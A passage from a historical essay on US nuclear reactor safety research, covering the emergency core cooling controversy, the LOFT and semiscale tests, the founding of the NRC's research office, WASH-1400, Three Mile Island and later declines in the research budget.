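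The AEC's regulatory staff thought the task force was too optimistic and the test data were inadequate. The ACRS was more critical, because it had hoped for ideas about designing a reactor that could survive a molten core, and the task force had recommended only a small effort in that direction. The task force had also given little attention to zirconium, the metal in the fuel cladding. Zirconium melts at about 3,600 degrees Fahrenheit, but it reacts with steam at much lower temperatures. The reaction gives off heat and hydrogen and makes the metal brittle. Brittle cladding may shatter when emergency water hits it, and water flows much less easily through broken fuel than between upright rods.

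### The test that kept slipping

The AEC had been planning an experiment that could help, the LOFT reactor in Idaho. LOFT was originally meant to let a loss-of-coolant accident run its course and see what happened, but in 1967 the AEC changed it to a test of whether emergency cooling worked. Phillips Petroleum, the contractor, planned to begin with small rigs that used electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Its engineers would then run a real 50-megawatt reactor for at least twenty hours, open a break in a pipe, and turn on the emergency water. In the last series of tests, they would deliver the water more slowly than the design called for, to find out how much margin there was.

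Phillips scheduled the nuclear tests for 1971 and 1972. By early 1970 the AEC expected the first one in late 1974, but it took place in December 1978. The change of purpose alone halted most construction for two years. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, thought Phillips managed the project badly, and the AEC arranged for a new company, majority-owned by the aerospace firm Aerojet-General, to take it over. Shaw also insisted on quality standards like those for a commercial power station. Phillips objected that this made little sense for a reactor built to undergo an accident. But Shaw had a fair point, since a faulty valve could make a test result impossible to interpret.

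The AEC's annual spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The Vietnam War had strained the federal budget, and both the commissioners and the Joint Committee wanted a commercial breeder reactor quickly. Shaw cut the research on water-cooled reactors and spent more on breeder safety, which received $7 million in fiscal 1970.

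Walker and Wellock write that the AEC diverted money from LOFT. In Walker's longer account, LOFT's yearly allocation rose slowly while its costs also rose, so the sharpest cuts fell on other tests, some of which stopped altogether. According to Idaho National Laboratory's own history, *Proving the Principle*, some people at the Idaho site believed that Shaw was robbing LOFT to pay for breeders. On any of these accounts, research on the reactors that utilities were ordering lost ground to research on breeders, which were not yet for sale.

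The government's budget office asked the AEC why it needed to spend more on safety research when it was licensing so many reactors as safe. The AEC answered that most of those licences were only construction permits, and that it still had many safety issues to resolve before the plants could run. The vendors' representatives regarded a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe as unrealistic, and one told the AEC that "things don't break that way". The vendors also declined to pay for much more of the research. According to one ACRS staff member, they thought the AEC should pay for the answers because it and the ACRS had raised the questions.

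As in the 1950s, the regulators had no research budget of their own. They could ask Shaw's division for results, but could not order an experiment or move money to one. In 1971 a member of that division said it spent less than $1 million a year in direct support of the regulatory staff. Because the AEC owned the test facilities, the regulators depended for them on colleagues whose main job was to develop new reactors, rather than on vendors.

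### A nine-inch core

The first serious trouble came in November and December 1970, when the Idaho researchers ran four "semiscale" tests of emergency cooling on a rig meant to help prepare for LOFT. They heated a mock core with electricity, opened a break so that the cooling water escaped, and pumped in emergency water. The emergency water should have refilled the vessel and covered the core. Instead, steam pressure in the vessel held it back, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The researchers reported in February 1971 that the tests indicated "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

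A power reactor's core was 144 inches long, while the rig's mock core was nine. A power reactor also had two to four separate loops of cooling pipe, so some of the emergency water might have reached the core through the unbroken loops. The rig had only one loop, and the break was in it. The channels inside the vessel were also different. Because of these differences, nobody could conclude from the rig that emergency cooling would fail in a power station.

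The methods engineers used to calculate the course of an accident had not predicted the test results, which surprised the Idaho researchers too. The claim that full-size plants were safe rested on the same kind of method. One scientist who worked on the tests still felt fairly sure that emergency water would flood a real core, but said that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

Oak Ridge's cladding research challenged the vendors more directly because it tested the same property they had. Industry experiments had indicated that the fuel tubes would swell by no more than 60 percent in an accident. Oak Ridge found that the swelling might exceed 100 percent, enough to obstruct the flow of water between the rods. The vendors also maintained that cladding would not fail below 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but at Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees,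 or 35 minutes at 1,950.

### Trying to keep it quiet

Harold Price, who still ran the AEC's licensing work, told the ACRS in March 1971 that his staff did not know whether they could still testify with reasonable assurance that the cooling systems in several new plants were adequate. He gave the problem to a task force under Stephen Hanauer, a nuclear engineer and former ACRS chairman, and asked for a paper within a month. Until then he wanted no public discussion of the tests.

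Hanauer soon learned that the Idaho team had taken the semiscale rig apart to build a better one and had no money to put it back together. Eight of the twelve researchers who supported LOFT were about to lose their jobs. "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" he asked a member of Shaw's division, who told him about the cladding results.

The AEC had several reasons to keep quiet about the semiscale tests. More than fifty applications were waiting, some regions were short of electricity, and the Joint Committee was already complaining about delays. Opponents of individual plants had begun to question emergency cooling at licensing hearings. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was also winning President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. The AEC did not tell the Joint Committee about the tests until two committee members heard of the problem on a visit to Idaho. Seaborg then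 wrote to the committee's chairman that the safety margins might not be as large as predicted, and the committee released the letter. On 26 May the *Washington Post* reported the tests on its front page.

The next day a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) met regulators and members of Shaw's division at O'Hare airport in Chicago. According to the committee's minutes, *Reactor Safety Research Subcommittee Meeting* (1971), a member of the regulatory staff named Rosen said that the existing codes could not predict what would happen if a large pipe broke on the side that carries cooled water back to the reactor. He said that the more they learned about emergency cooling, the worse it looked, but he thought it an acceptable risk to keep the reactors running until LOFT produced results. Someone from Shaw's division believed that German designers had recognised the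 danger of steam holding the water back, and that at least some of their reactors also injected water above the core.

Hanauer recalled that he had recently needed to redirect $100,000 of research money, and that Shaw's division had not been fully responsive until the need became absolute. The division was now asking vendors and utilities to contribute $5 million a year to a joint safety programme, with most of the work to be done at the national laboratories. David Okrent, an ACRS member, asked whether that would move the research further from what the regulators needed. A member of Shaw's division replied that industry would support only work that met those needs, presumably because the companies wanted licences. Hanauer suggested making vendors responsive by withholding the licences.

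The AEC did use its licensing power that June, when it announced interim criteria for emergency cooling that took effect at once, before Hanauer's task force had finished. After a loss-of-coolant accident, the calculated cladding temperature could not exceed 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit, no more than 1 percent of the cladding could react with water or steam, and the core had to cool down before the cladding turned brittle. Drawing on the semiscale tests, the AEC also told vendors to assume that any emergency water injected while the reactor was still emptying would be lost. Some plants had to run at lower power as a result, by an estimated 7 or 8 percent at two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida and 2 percent at Indian Point II in New York.

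A small government experiment changed the operating limits of commercial reactors within about seven months. Walker nevertheless judges that the AEC published the criteria so quickly for mainly political reasons. It could have waited for better data, but it hoped to settle the matter before the Joint Committee's hearings on licensing began three days later. He also thinks the AEC's critics ignored other tests that had matched predictions and the pessimistic assumptions already in the AEC's reviews. In his view the technical problem was real but solvable, and the AEC's attempts at reassurance turned it into "a public relations disaster".

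### Twenty-two thousand pages

The best-known critics were the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in the Vietnam War and the arms race. In July 1971 it published a report in which it argued that emergency cooling systems were "likely to fail" in an accident. The report contained no new data and relied heavily on the semiscale tests, from which it drew stronger conclusions than such a small rig could support. In October the group also attacked the interim criteria, which it said allowed too high a temperature and relied on inadequate computer codes.

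Some laboratory scientists expressed similar doubts more quietly. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety work at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff were not sure the 2,300-degree limit would always prevent brittle cladding. In November 1971 the AEC ordered a public hearing on whether to keep the criteria. The following month the board considering Indian Point II announced that it did not have enough information about emergency cooling to license the plant.

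The hearing began in January 1972. It lasted 135 days over about a year and a half, according to *ECCS Integrity Questioned*, an online history of the dispute, and the transcript ran to more than 22,000 pages. The participants were the four American reactor vendors, a group of utilities, three states, and a coalition of about sixty citizens' groups, for which the Union of Concerned Scientists did the technical work. In *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, the Union's own account of the hearing, Ford and Kendall (1974) wrote that the public had never before been able to examine how the AEC made its safety policy. They also pointed out that the hearing board was made up of AEC employees.

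The AEC's staff defended the procedure, with some reason, in the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973). Each side could question the other's witnesses, and the citizens' coalition had used more than 50 of the first 122 days to do so. The AEC had released internal memoranda that it could have withheld, and even secretaries' notes of talks between the staff and their consultants. But the board refused to hear arguments about how likely a loss-of-coolant accident was, what would happen if the core melted, or whether a particular vendor's design met the criteria. The staff explained that a standard for emergency cooling has to assume that the accident has already happened. That is reasonable, but excluding these subjects kept the questions that worried the public most out of the largest hearing the AEC had held on reactor safety.

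Besides thirteen witnesses for its own position, the staff called five people from Oak Ridge and seven from Aerojet Nuclear, the company that now ran the reactor safety work in Idaho. Some of these twelve disagreed with the staff, at least at first. The staff also put on the record the views of two of its own members who largely rejected its original position. In 1956 the AEC had tried to keep a critical ACRS letter confidential, but by 1972 its contractors' scientists were criticising its safety rules under questioning by its opponents.

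Testifying may still have taken some courage. Articles in *Science* alleged that Shaw's division had forbidden safety researchers to speak directly to the regulatory staff, and Idaho National Laboratory's history describes a belief among employees that managers got rid of people who dissented. Budget cuts were also a cause of the layoffs, so it is hard to know how far the layoffs were punishment for dissent.

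The hearing makes it hard to call the laboratories either independent or captive. The vendors had shown no interest in running tests like semiscale, and had spent years telling the AEC that much of its safety research was unnecessary. Without government laboratories, it would probably have taken longer to discover that emergency water could miss the core. But the AEC decided which tests the laboratories could afford and, for a while, who was told the results. The scientists had the knowledge we would expect under the first explanation, an origin in state programmes. They lacked a sponsor whose only job was safety, which Congress could have given them without replacing any of them.

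### Whose calculations?

The vendors still did most of the calculations. The 1971 criteria described acceptable methods for predicting an accident, and each vendor applied them to its own reactors. Hanauer's task force had examined the computer programs with help from Idaho. Most of its members thought the results erred on the side of caution, while others considered the programs unproven on important points. In April 1973 the AEC was still developing versions based on its own research, and hoped to have them at the beginning of 1974.

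Without a finished code of its own, the staff proposed requirements for the vendors' codes. These would have to calculate the swelling and bursting of cladding explicitly, which the staff expected to have a significant effect on the predicted temperatures. Vendors of pressurised-water reactors had been multiplying the average flow of water in the core by a fixed factor of 0.8 to estimate the flow in its hottest channel, and would now have to calculate the flow through the hottest region. All vendors would also have to show how sensitive their results were to choices such as how finely the code divided up the reactor. This gave the regulators a good deal of influence over codes they did not own, although they could not yet check a vendor's result with a separate one.

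The staff refused to rely on the vendors' calculations of the stress on hot cladding when cold water strikes it, which the vendors used to argue that the tubes would survive. The staff answered that nobody had measured the strength of zirconium containing varying amounts of oxygen, so the calculations had little basis. Two of the vendors had also each told the hearing that the other's approach was wrong.

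### 2,200 degrees and 17 percent

At the hearing, proposals for the rule ranged from a temperature limit of 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit to something close to a halt on licensing. The staff settled on 2,200 degrees, 100 below the interim limit, because of evidence from Oak Ridge about the cladding becoming brittle. They said that 2,300 would have been low enough to keep the cladding from melting.

Researchers there had heated pieces of cladding in steam and then slowly squeezed them until they broke. Six samples that had spent only two minutes at 2,400 degrees snapped without bending, even though more than 65 percent of each wall was still metal that should have been tough enough to bend, judging by tests at lower temperatures. The staff attributed this to zirconium dissolving more oxygen as it gets hotter, which hardens the metal that has not yet oxidized. Above about 2,200 degrees, measuring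 the damaged layer is therefore not enough to determine how brittle the whole tube is.

The vendors called this an insufficient reason. One, Babcock & Wilcox, argued that the Oak Ridge samples had been hotter than the researchers reported and that too little steam had reached them. The staff thought the objection might have merit and asked for better experiments. But if the measurements above 2,200 degrees were doubtful, that was another reason not to let reactors get that hot. The staff promised to reconsider the limit when new data arrived.

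The other new limit capped calculated oxidation at 17 percent of the cladding's thickness anywhere in the core, counting all the oxygen the metal had absorbed as if it had formed oxide. For a wall 0.6 millimetres thick, that allows about 0.1 millimetres of metal to oxidise. If the tube swells so that its circumference grows by half, the wall thins to 0.4 millimetres and the allowance drops to less than 0.07. If the tube bursts, steam gets inside, and the calculation has to include oxidation on both surfaces. Every plant's safety case therefore had to take account of Oak Ridge's swelling results.

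The AEC adopted both limits in December 1973. It kept three of the four interim criteria with changes of wording, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). After two years of argument, it had lowered the temperature limit by 100 degrees, and the tighter calculation rules probably mattered as much.

Many reactor engineers thought the resulting rule was too strict. A report that the Federation of American Scientists (1975) quoted said so, and also said that no computer code could yet adequately describe the flow of water in a reactor during an accident. Both could be true, because a regulator who cannot calculate the safety margin has to make pessimistic assumptions about it. LOFT's nuclear tests later helped to measure how pessimistic the rule was, and the NRC relaxed its calculation requirements in 1988.

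The dissenting testimony did not close any plants. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, and his fellow petitioners asked the AEC to shut down twenty reactors or reduce their power, arguing that nobody had shown their emergency cooling to be effective. The AEC refused, and in May 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal. The judges reasoned that if hostile testimony at a safety hearing could force a shutdown, the agency could never consider stricter standards without putting its existing plants in question. The ruling protected the AEC's freedom to hold such hearings, but it also meant that a laboratory scientist's doubts had legal force only if the agency adopted them.

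Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist, became chair of the AEC while the hearing was still going on. In 1973 she moved safety research on water-cooled reactors from Shaw's division to a new one and pressed for a large increase in its budget. In September 1974 a senior technical specialist at the Idaho laboratory resigned, and his letter accusing the AEC of neglecting safety appeared on the front page of the *New York Times*. Congress voted to break up the agency that autumn. *ECCS Integrity Questioned* treats the breakup as the final result of the cooling dispute, but Nixon had also wanted a new agency for all kinds of energy research.

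## From 1975 to 1990: a separate regulator with its own research office

The NRC began work in January 1975 with the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and unresolved disputes. Congress had mixed reasons for creating it, according to Walker and Wellock. Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, while President Nixon, after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, wanted an agency that would license nuclear plants faster. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 responded to both concerns by splitting the AEC. It gave licensing to the NRC and moved the AEC's laboratories, weapons work and reactor development to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

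The split could have left the regulators worse informed, because the laboratories now belonged to an agency that developed reactors. To prevent this, Congress put an Office of Research inside the NRC. Ashok Thadani, the office's director in 2001, quoted its original aim in the NRC's *Role and Direction of Nuclear Regulatory Research* as "an independent capability for developing and analyzing technical information".

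### What the law lets the regulator demand

The part of the Act that created the office, now *42 USC 5845*, is less than a page long. The commissioners appoint the director of research and can dismiss the director at will. The director may report directly to them, recommends the research that licensing requires, and can have it done in-house or pay others to do it.

The more unusual provisions apply to the rest of the government. The head of every federal agency must supply the research services that the NRC "deems necessary" and requests, and the NRC reimburses the cost. Agencies must also give the NRC information and physical access to their facilities, to help it acquire "the expertise necessary to perform its licensing and related regulatory functions". So Congress expected the regulators to learn by being in the laboratories as well as by reading their reports.

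Hanauer had depended on Shaw's division for research, but after 1974 the regulator decided what research it needed and had its own money to pay for it. The other agencies' duty on priorities is weaker. They only have to "cooperate" in setting them, so a busy laboratory could still put the NRC's work behind its own. The access clause covers only federal agencies, and the NRC's power over companies such as Westinghouse still came from the 1954 Act and the licences. The clause was valuable because the government had laboratories the NRC could use, and it would achieve very little in a field where no federal agency owned anything a regulator needed to see.

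Congress did not want the NRC to become a second reactor developer. In its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 1984/85* (1983), the NRC described its mandate as research for "confirmatory assessment", meaning checking safety claims. West, Thomas and Iyengar give the same account from inside the office in *A Strong and Viable Technical Service Organization*. The Office of Research steps in when the industry's research may not cover a question fully, so that the agency can "confirm or refute" the industry's position.

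### LOFT loses its water

LOFT's first nuclear test finally took place on 9 December 1978. By then the NRC was paying for the programme, and the contractor EG&G Idaho ran it at the Energy Department's laboratory.

*Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) describes the reactor as a scale model of a commercial pressurised-water plant with four cooling loops. One working loop represented three of the four. A second loop ended in fast-opening valves, which simulated a completely broken pipe with water pouring out of both ends. LOFT's vessel and pipes had a volume of about 7.6 cubic metres, compared with roughly 347 at Trojan, a plant in Oregon, so the scale was about 1 to 45. LOFT's core had 1,300 fuel rods, each 1.68 metres long, while Zion, a plant near Chicago, had 39,372 rods more than twice as long.

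The hottest fuel in LOFT could still produce as much heat per metre of rod as the hottest fuel in Zion. In the second test it produced 39.4 kilowatts per metre, a typical figure for a commercial plant. The rods were made of the same materials as commercial fuel. LOFT was a great improvement on the electrically heated semiscale rig.

For the first test, the operators ran the reactor at 25 megawatts, half its full power, and then opened the valves. Within about a second, steam had begun to blanket the hottest fuel and the cladding temperature rose sharply, peaking at 960 degrees Fahrenheit after just under six seconds. The Idaho engineers had predicted the rise with RELAP4, a safety code written at their own laboratory, but they had not predicted the cooling that followed. By eight seconds the whole core had cooled to the temperature of the water around it, before the first emergency pump started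 at twelve seconds.

The explanation lies in a simple balance:

dM/dt = W_in − W_out

M is the mass of water in the reactor vessel, W_in is the flow entering from the unbroken loop and W_out is the flow escaping through the broken inlet pipe. At first far more water left than entered. After about three and a half seconds the water reaching the break was hot enough to boil as it escaped, and a mixture of steam and water gets through an opening much more slowly than water does. The pumps in the unbroken loop were still pushing in cooler water, so for about two seconds more water entered than left, and the surplus flowed down the side of the vessel and up through the core. RELAP4 had overestimated the flow out of the broken pipe by as much as 120 kilograms a second, so in the calculation the flow through the core stalled.

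The second test, on 12 May 1979, ran at 37 megawatts. The cladding reached 1,186 degrees and then cooled early again.

Some engineers suspected that the thermometers, which the Idaho team had attached to the outside of the cladding, were acting as small fins and cooling the rods they were measuring. Researchers in Idaho, Germany and Switzerland compared rods with and without the thermometers. Modro and colleagues concluded that the early cooling was real, but that the thermometers made the peak temperature look somewhat lower than it was. In 1989 nobody had yet settled how large a correction to apply.

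In June 1982 the operators prevented the lucky early cooling by disconnecting the flywheels that would have kept the pumps turning and switching the pumps off within a second of the break. The cladding peaked at about 1,480 degrees, some 720 below the legal limit, and emergency water had cooled all of it by 65 seconds after the break.

In the LOFT tests, only a small part of the emergency water escaped through the break, compared with about 90 percent in the semiscale tests. Modro and colleagues judged that a large pipe break was much less severe than engineers had first expected. The vendors who had called the 1973 rule too strict were largely right on this point, and these government tests gave the public better reason to believe them than the vendors' own calculations could.

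### Checking a real plant, step by step

LOFT was a test reactor, so its results could be applied to commercial reactors only through calculation. Leach and Linebarger (1979) did this for Zion in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0*. Although this was a research study and Zion was already running, the work followed most of the steps of a confirmatory analysis in a licence review.

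1. Choose the accident. They took the complete break of one of the four pipes that return water to the reactor. The regulator can make this choice alone, although in a licence review the staff usually start from the applicant's list of accidents.

2. Obtain the plant data. The model needed Zion's heat output of 3,540 megawatts, the 18,400 kilograms of water flowing through the core each second, the pressure, and the dimensions of the fuel, vessel and pipes. Such figures come from the vendor and the owner. Here the regulator relies on the company almost entirely.

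3. Build the model. Analysts divide the vessel and pipes into separate volumes, and the code keeps account of the mass, energy and momentum passing between them. They also choose formulas for boiling and for the flow through a break. This takes a good deal of judgement, but the regulator's analysts do not need the applicant for it.

4. Run the code. The government had two main ones for this purpose, RELAP from Idaho and TRAC from Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The NRC later combined them in TRACE, short for TRAC/RELAP Advanced Computational Engine, as it explained in the NRC's *Research Activities FY 2010-FY 2011* (2010).

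5. Compare the code with experiments. After the first LOFT test the Idaho team reduced the calculated flow through the break by about 15 percent. They also told the code to treat the escaping water as boiling once 0.25 percent of it was steam, instead of 2 percent. The revised model then reproduced the early cooling. But when they used it to predict the second test, it came closer to the peak temperature and missed the early cooling again. TRAC missed it too, until analysts changed the conditions under which it let water touch the hot metal again. No applicant had any part in this step.

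6. Question the applicant about differences. In a licence review the staff would rely on the applicant again here, since only the company can say why its own model behaves as it does. For Zion there was nobody to question, and the Idaho laboratory passed the results to the NRC's licensing staff.

Zion's calculated behaviour closely matched LOFT's measured behaviour. From this, Leach and Linebarger concluded that LOFT was a fair model of a commercial plant and that the 1973 rule was much more cautious than anyone had realised. The first conclusion needs some care because nobody had measured a pipe break at Zion. Leach and Linebarger were comparing an experiment at one scale with a calculation at another, and a code with a hidden error about the effect of size might still have produced the match. Their case relied on the same code having overestimated the temperatures in LOFT, which suggested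 that its errors were on the safe side.

### A rule that allows realistic answers

The 1973 rule required companies to add 20 percent to the standard estimate of decay heat. An hour after shutdown, a core that had been producing 3,000 megawatts still gives off about 32 megawatts, so the rule added about 6 megawatts. Once the calculation showed steam blanketing a piece of cladding, companies also could not assume that water would wet that piece again while the reactor was still emptying. Cladding had rewetted in this way in LOFT's first two nuclear tests, so the rule prevented companies from counting on an effect that the government's own reactor had demonstrated.

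In September 1988 the NRC let companies choose between the old method and calculating the accident as realistically as possible. Companies that chose the realistic calculation also had to estimate its uncertainty and show with high probability that the plant would stay within the 1973 limits on temperature and oxidation, which did not change.

The NRC took "high probability" to mean about 95 percent. Suppose, as an invented example, that a realistic calculation gives a peak of 1,500 degrees and that the uncertainties amount to a standard deviation of 200. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95 percent of outcomes lie below

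1,500 + 1.645 × 200 = 1,829 degrees

and the plant passes by a comfortable margin. In practice nobody knows the shape of the distribution, and a single run of the code can take a long time. Analysts later adopted a shortcut in which they run the code many times and draw the uncertain inputs at random each time. The chance that all n runs fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95ⁿ. With 59 runs that chance is 4.9 percent, so the highest of the 59 results exceeds the 95th percentile with slightly more than 95 percent confidence.

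LOFT provided the only data from a complete reactor system with a nuclear core, and Modro and colleagues called it "instrumental" in the NRC's effort to quantify the codes' errors. They also reported in 1989, a year after the rule changed, that newer versions of RELAP and TRAC still did not calculate the early cooling well. A company using the realistic method therefore had to allow for this weakness.

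The new rule let utilities apply for more power or more flexible operation, and the companies had to work out the uncertainty. The regulator's independent research had led it to loosen a requirement. That does not count against its independence, because a regulator that knows how much safety margin exists can safely give up some of it.

### One chance in twenty thousand

LOFT showed what would happen after a large pipe broke, but not how often one would break. The AEC had wanted to know this since Brookhaven's experts guessed at it in 1957. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes his meeting that March with Hanauer, who was by then a technical adviser to the agency. According to a history page on the NRC's website, AEC officials also wanted to convince the public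 that reactor accidents were very unlikely.

Rasmussen's team, which included AEC staff, started with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and asked at each stage whether the next safety system would work, which produced a branching diagram called an event tree. For each system they then worked backwards, in a fault tree, to the pumps, valves, wires and human mistakes that could make it fail. Multiplying the frequency of the first failure by the probabilities along a branch gives the frequency of that sequence of events. As an illustration, if a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of reactor operation and emergency cooling fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it, both happen once in 100,000 years of operation.

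Two pumps that each fail once in 100 attempts should both fail only once in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but a single cause can disable both. In March 1975 a technician using a candle to look for air leaks at Browns Ferry, a TVA plant in Alabama, set fire to the insulation around some electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor.

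The team studied two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The NRC published the final report, the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), in October 1975. It estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With a hundred reactors, that is one melted core every 200 years on average. Most such accidents would kill few people or none. The worst one considered would cause about 3,300 early deaths, with a chance of one in a billion per reactor per year. The executive summary compared these figures with the risks of fires, dam failures, air crashes and other disasters, and concluded that nuclear power was far safer.

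Critics inside and outside the NRC objected that the team had missed many routes to an accident and that the data did not support the comparisons in the summary. In July 1977 the commissioners set up a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Its September 1978 report praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of core melting was too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate.

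The government had paid for this study, its own staff had worked on it, and no vendor controlled it. It still overstated the certainty of its findings in a way that suited the AEC, which had ordered the study and wanted good news. Outside experts appointed by the new commissioners corrected it, and the commissioners accepted their advice even though it was embarrassing.

### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and the cooling water began to escape. The control room instruments did not show this clearly. The emergency cooling system started as it should, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow to a trickle. About half of the core melted. The containment held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor escaped.

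The AEC, the NRC and the industry had all assumed that a loss-of-coolant accident would most likely begin with a break in a large pipe, and LOFT existed to study that case. But WASH-1400 had named small leaks and operator error as important causes of melting, as Wellock, the NRC's historian, points out. The agency had paid for this warning, published it and then disowned the report's summary, while LOFT, its largest experiment, continued to study large breaks. Similar malfunctions had also happened at other plants before the Three Mile Island accident, but Walker and Wellock report that nobody had put the information together or passed it on. More research money would not have fixed that. After the accident the NRC set up an office to review what happened at operating plants.

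During the crisis itself, the agency lacked more basic knowledge. Its engineers had studied carefully how to keep a core from melting, but they knew much less about what would happen once one had melted. Hydrogen had collected at the top of the reactor vessel, and the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, feared that it might burn or explode and break the vessel open, so he asked his staff to find out. The press warned of an explosion, and about 144,000 people left the area over five days, some of them because the governor had earlier advised pregnant women and families with small children to leave. The NRC then established that there was too little oxygen in the vessel for the hydrogen to burn.

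The research changed direction quickly. On 31 May 1979, nine weeks after the accident, the LOFT team opened the relief valve at the top of the pressuriser, the tank that keeps a reactor's water under pressure, with the reactor's nuclear heat off. They left the measurements unprocessed for three weeks so that analysts could finish their calculations without seeing the results. The pressuriser's gauge read full although steam had formed elsewhere in the system and the true level was lower. A similar reading had misled the operators in Pennsylvania. Four versions of the government's codes predicted the first part of the test correctly, but none predicted the later pressure accurately. Leach and Linebarger concluded that the codes for small breaks were less developed than those for large ones.

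### Where the money went

The NRC's research spending was around its height in the early 1980s. In fiscal 1982 it spent $220.3 million on research (more than $700 million at 2025 consumer prices), which was 47 percent of its total spending of $466.5 million. Around 1970 the AEC had spent about $23 million a year on safety research for water-cooled reactors, or about $57 million in 1982 dollars. Even excluding the roughly $20 million that the NRC spent on radioactive waste and advanced reactors, it was spending more than three times as much as the AEC had in real terms.

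The office spent only $12.6 million on salaries and benefits for its 276 staff, and $203.4 million on contracts, equipment and other support for the research. LOFT alone took $42.9 million, nearly a fifth of the research budget, and the NRC assigned three of its own staff to it.

For fiscal 1984 the NRC asked Congress for no LOFT money. It planned to concentrate on severe accidents (those in which the core melts), the relationship between operators and their equipment, and risk assessment. Spending on research into how severe accidents develop and how to limit them rose from $35.6 million in 1982 to an estimated $47.7 million in 1983. A consortium of ten countries took over LOFT through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, with the NRC on its management board. The last of the reactor's 44 experiments, in July 1985, deliberately damaged fuel by letting it overheat.

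Risk assessment also recovered, helped by the accident that WASH-1400 had partly foreseen. In 1990 the NRC published a successor to WASH-1400, NUREG-1150, which covered five plants: Surry, Peach Bottom, Zion, Sequoyah in Tennessee and Grand Gulf in Mississippi. Sandia National Laboratories led much of the work. The analysts gave ranges as well as single figures, and where data were lacking they used panels of experts and recorded the reasons for each judgement. Outside reviewers criticised the first draft, from 1987, and the NRC had much of the expert judgement redone. The average estimates of the yearly chance of serious core damage, counting only failures that began inside the plant, ran from about 4 in a million at Grand Gulf to about 60 in a million at Zion.

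The first estimate for Zion was several times higher because too many of its safety pumps relied on a single cooling-water system. The owner agreed to changes, and the analysts lowered the estimate. Independent knowledge of one plant had led to a repair that the general experiments at LOFT could not have prompted. But the analysts still had to learn from the owner how Zion's pumps and pipes fitted together.

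The money is good evidence that law and funding mattered, since the laboratories and many of the scientists were the same as in 1970. The timing does not fit perfectly, though, because Dixy Lee Ray made her changes at the AEC in 1973, before Congress acted, and the AEC had built most of LOFT. Congress could set up a capable research office within a year or two partly because the state had spent thirty years building up the laboratories and expertise that the office used.

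### The five questions, around 1985

By the mid-1980s the NRC produced a great deal of data about how accidents develop, while the companies produced most of the data about their own plants. In its 1983 budget request, the agency described its research as an independent source of information "to be used together with information furnished by applicants or licensees".

The Energy Department owned the large test facilities. The 1974 Act entitled the NRC to buy time on them, but the NRC could not make anyone keep them open. The government planned to close every large American facility for experiments on the kind of commercial reactor then in use, according to the National Academies' *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research*, part of a 1986 review of the programme.

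The NRC was strongest in calculation tools. Unlike the AEC in 1973, it could run its own finished codes, RELAP5 and TRAC, and check them against LOFT's results. Its disagreements with vendors were now about specific formulas and measurements.

Most of the experts who did the research still worked for the laboratories' contractors. Licensees paid fees, but the money went to the Treasury, and Congress financed almost all of the NRC's budget from general funds, so the companies had no direct control over the agency's research spending.

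The National Academies committee found that fewer and fewer of the research office's senior staff had experience of doing research. It attributed part of the decline to a 1981 merger with the office that wrote standards, whose former staff had gradually filled the research managers' jobs. The licensing and research offices had little real contact, and the summaries that researchers wrote for the licensing staff seemed to go unread or unused. The budget contained almost no research on human factors, seven years after operators' actions had contributed to the core melt at Three Mile Island. The committee thought that stable funding alone would not fix any of these problems.

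The 1974 Act let the NRC compel access to other agencies' laboratories, and its licensing power let it compel access to the companies' records. Neither power could give the NRC results from experiments that nobody had done, and by 1986 the government was preparing to close the facilities where it could do them.

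## From 1990 to 2026: smaller research budgets, shared testing and staff losses

In fiscal 1982 the LOFT reactor alone cost the NRC $42.9 million. In fiscal 2000 the whole Office of Research had $42 million for its projects, and each dollar bought a little over half as much as in 1982.

| Fiscal year | Research funding | At 2025 prices, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $203 million | $680 million |
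| 1993 | $100 million | $220 million |
| 2000 | $42 million | $80 million |
| 2015 | $50 million | $70 million |

The figures for 1982 and 2015 leave out the salaries of the office's own staff, and the figure for 2000 appears to as well. In dollars, the NRC's total spending was almost the same in 2000 as in 1982, about $465 million. Research, including salaries, fell from 47 percent of that total to about 13 percent.

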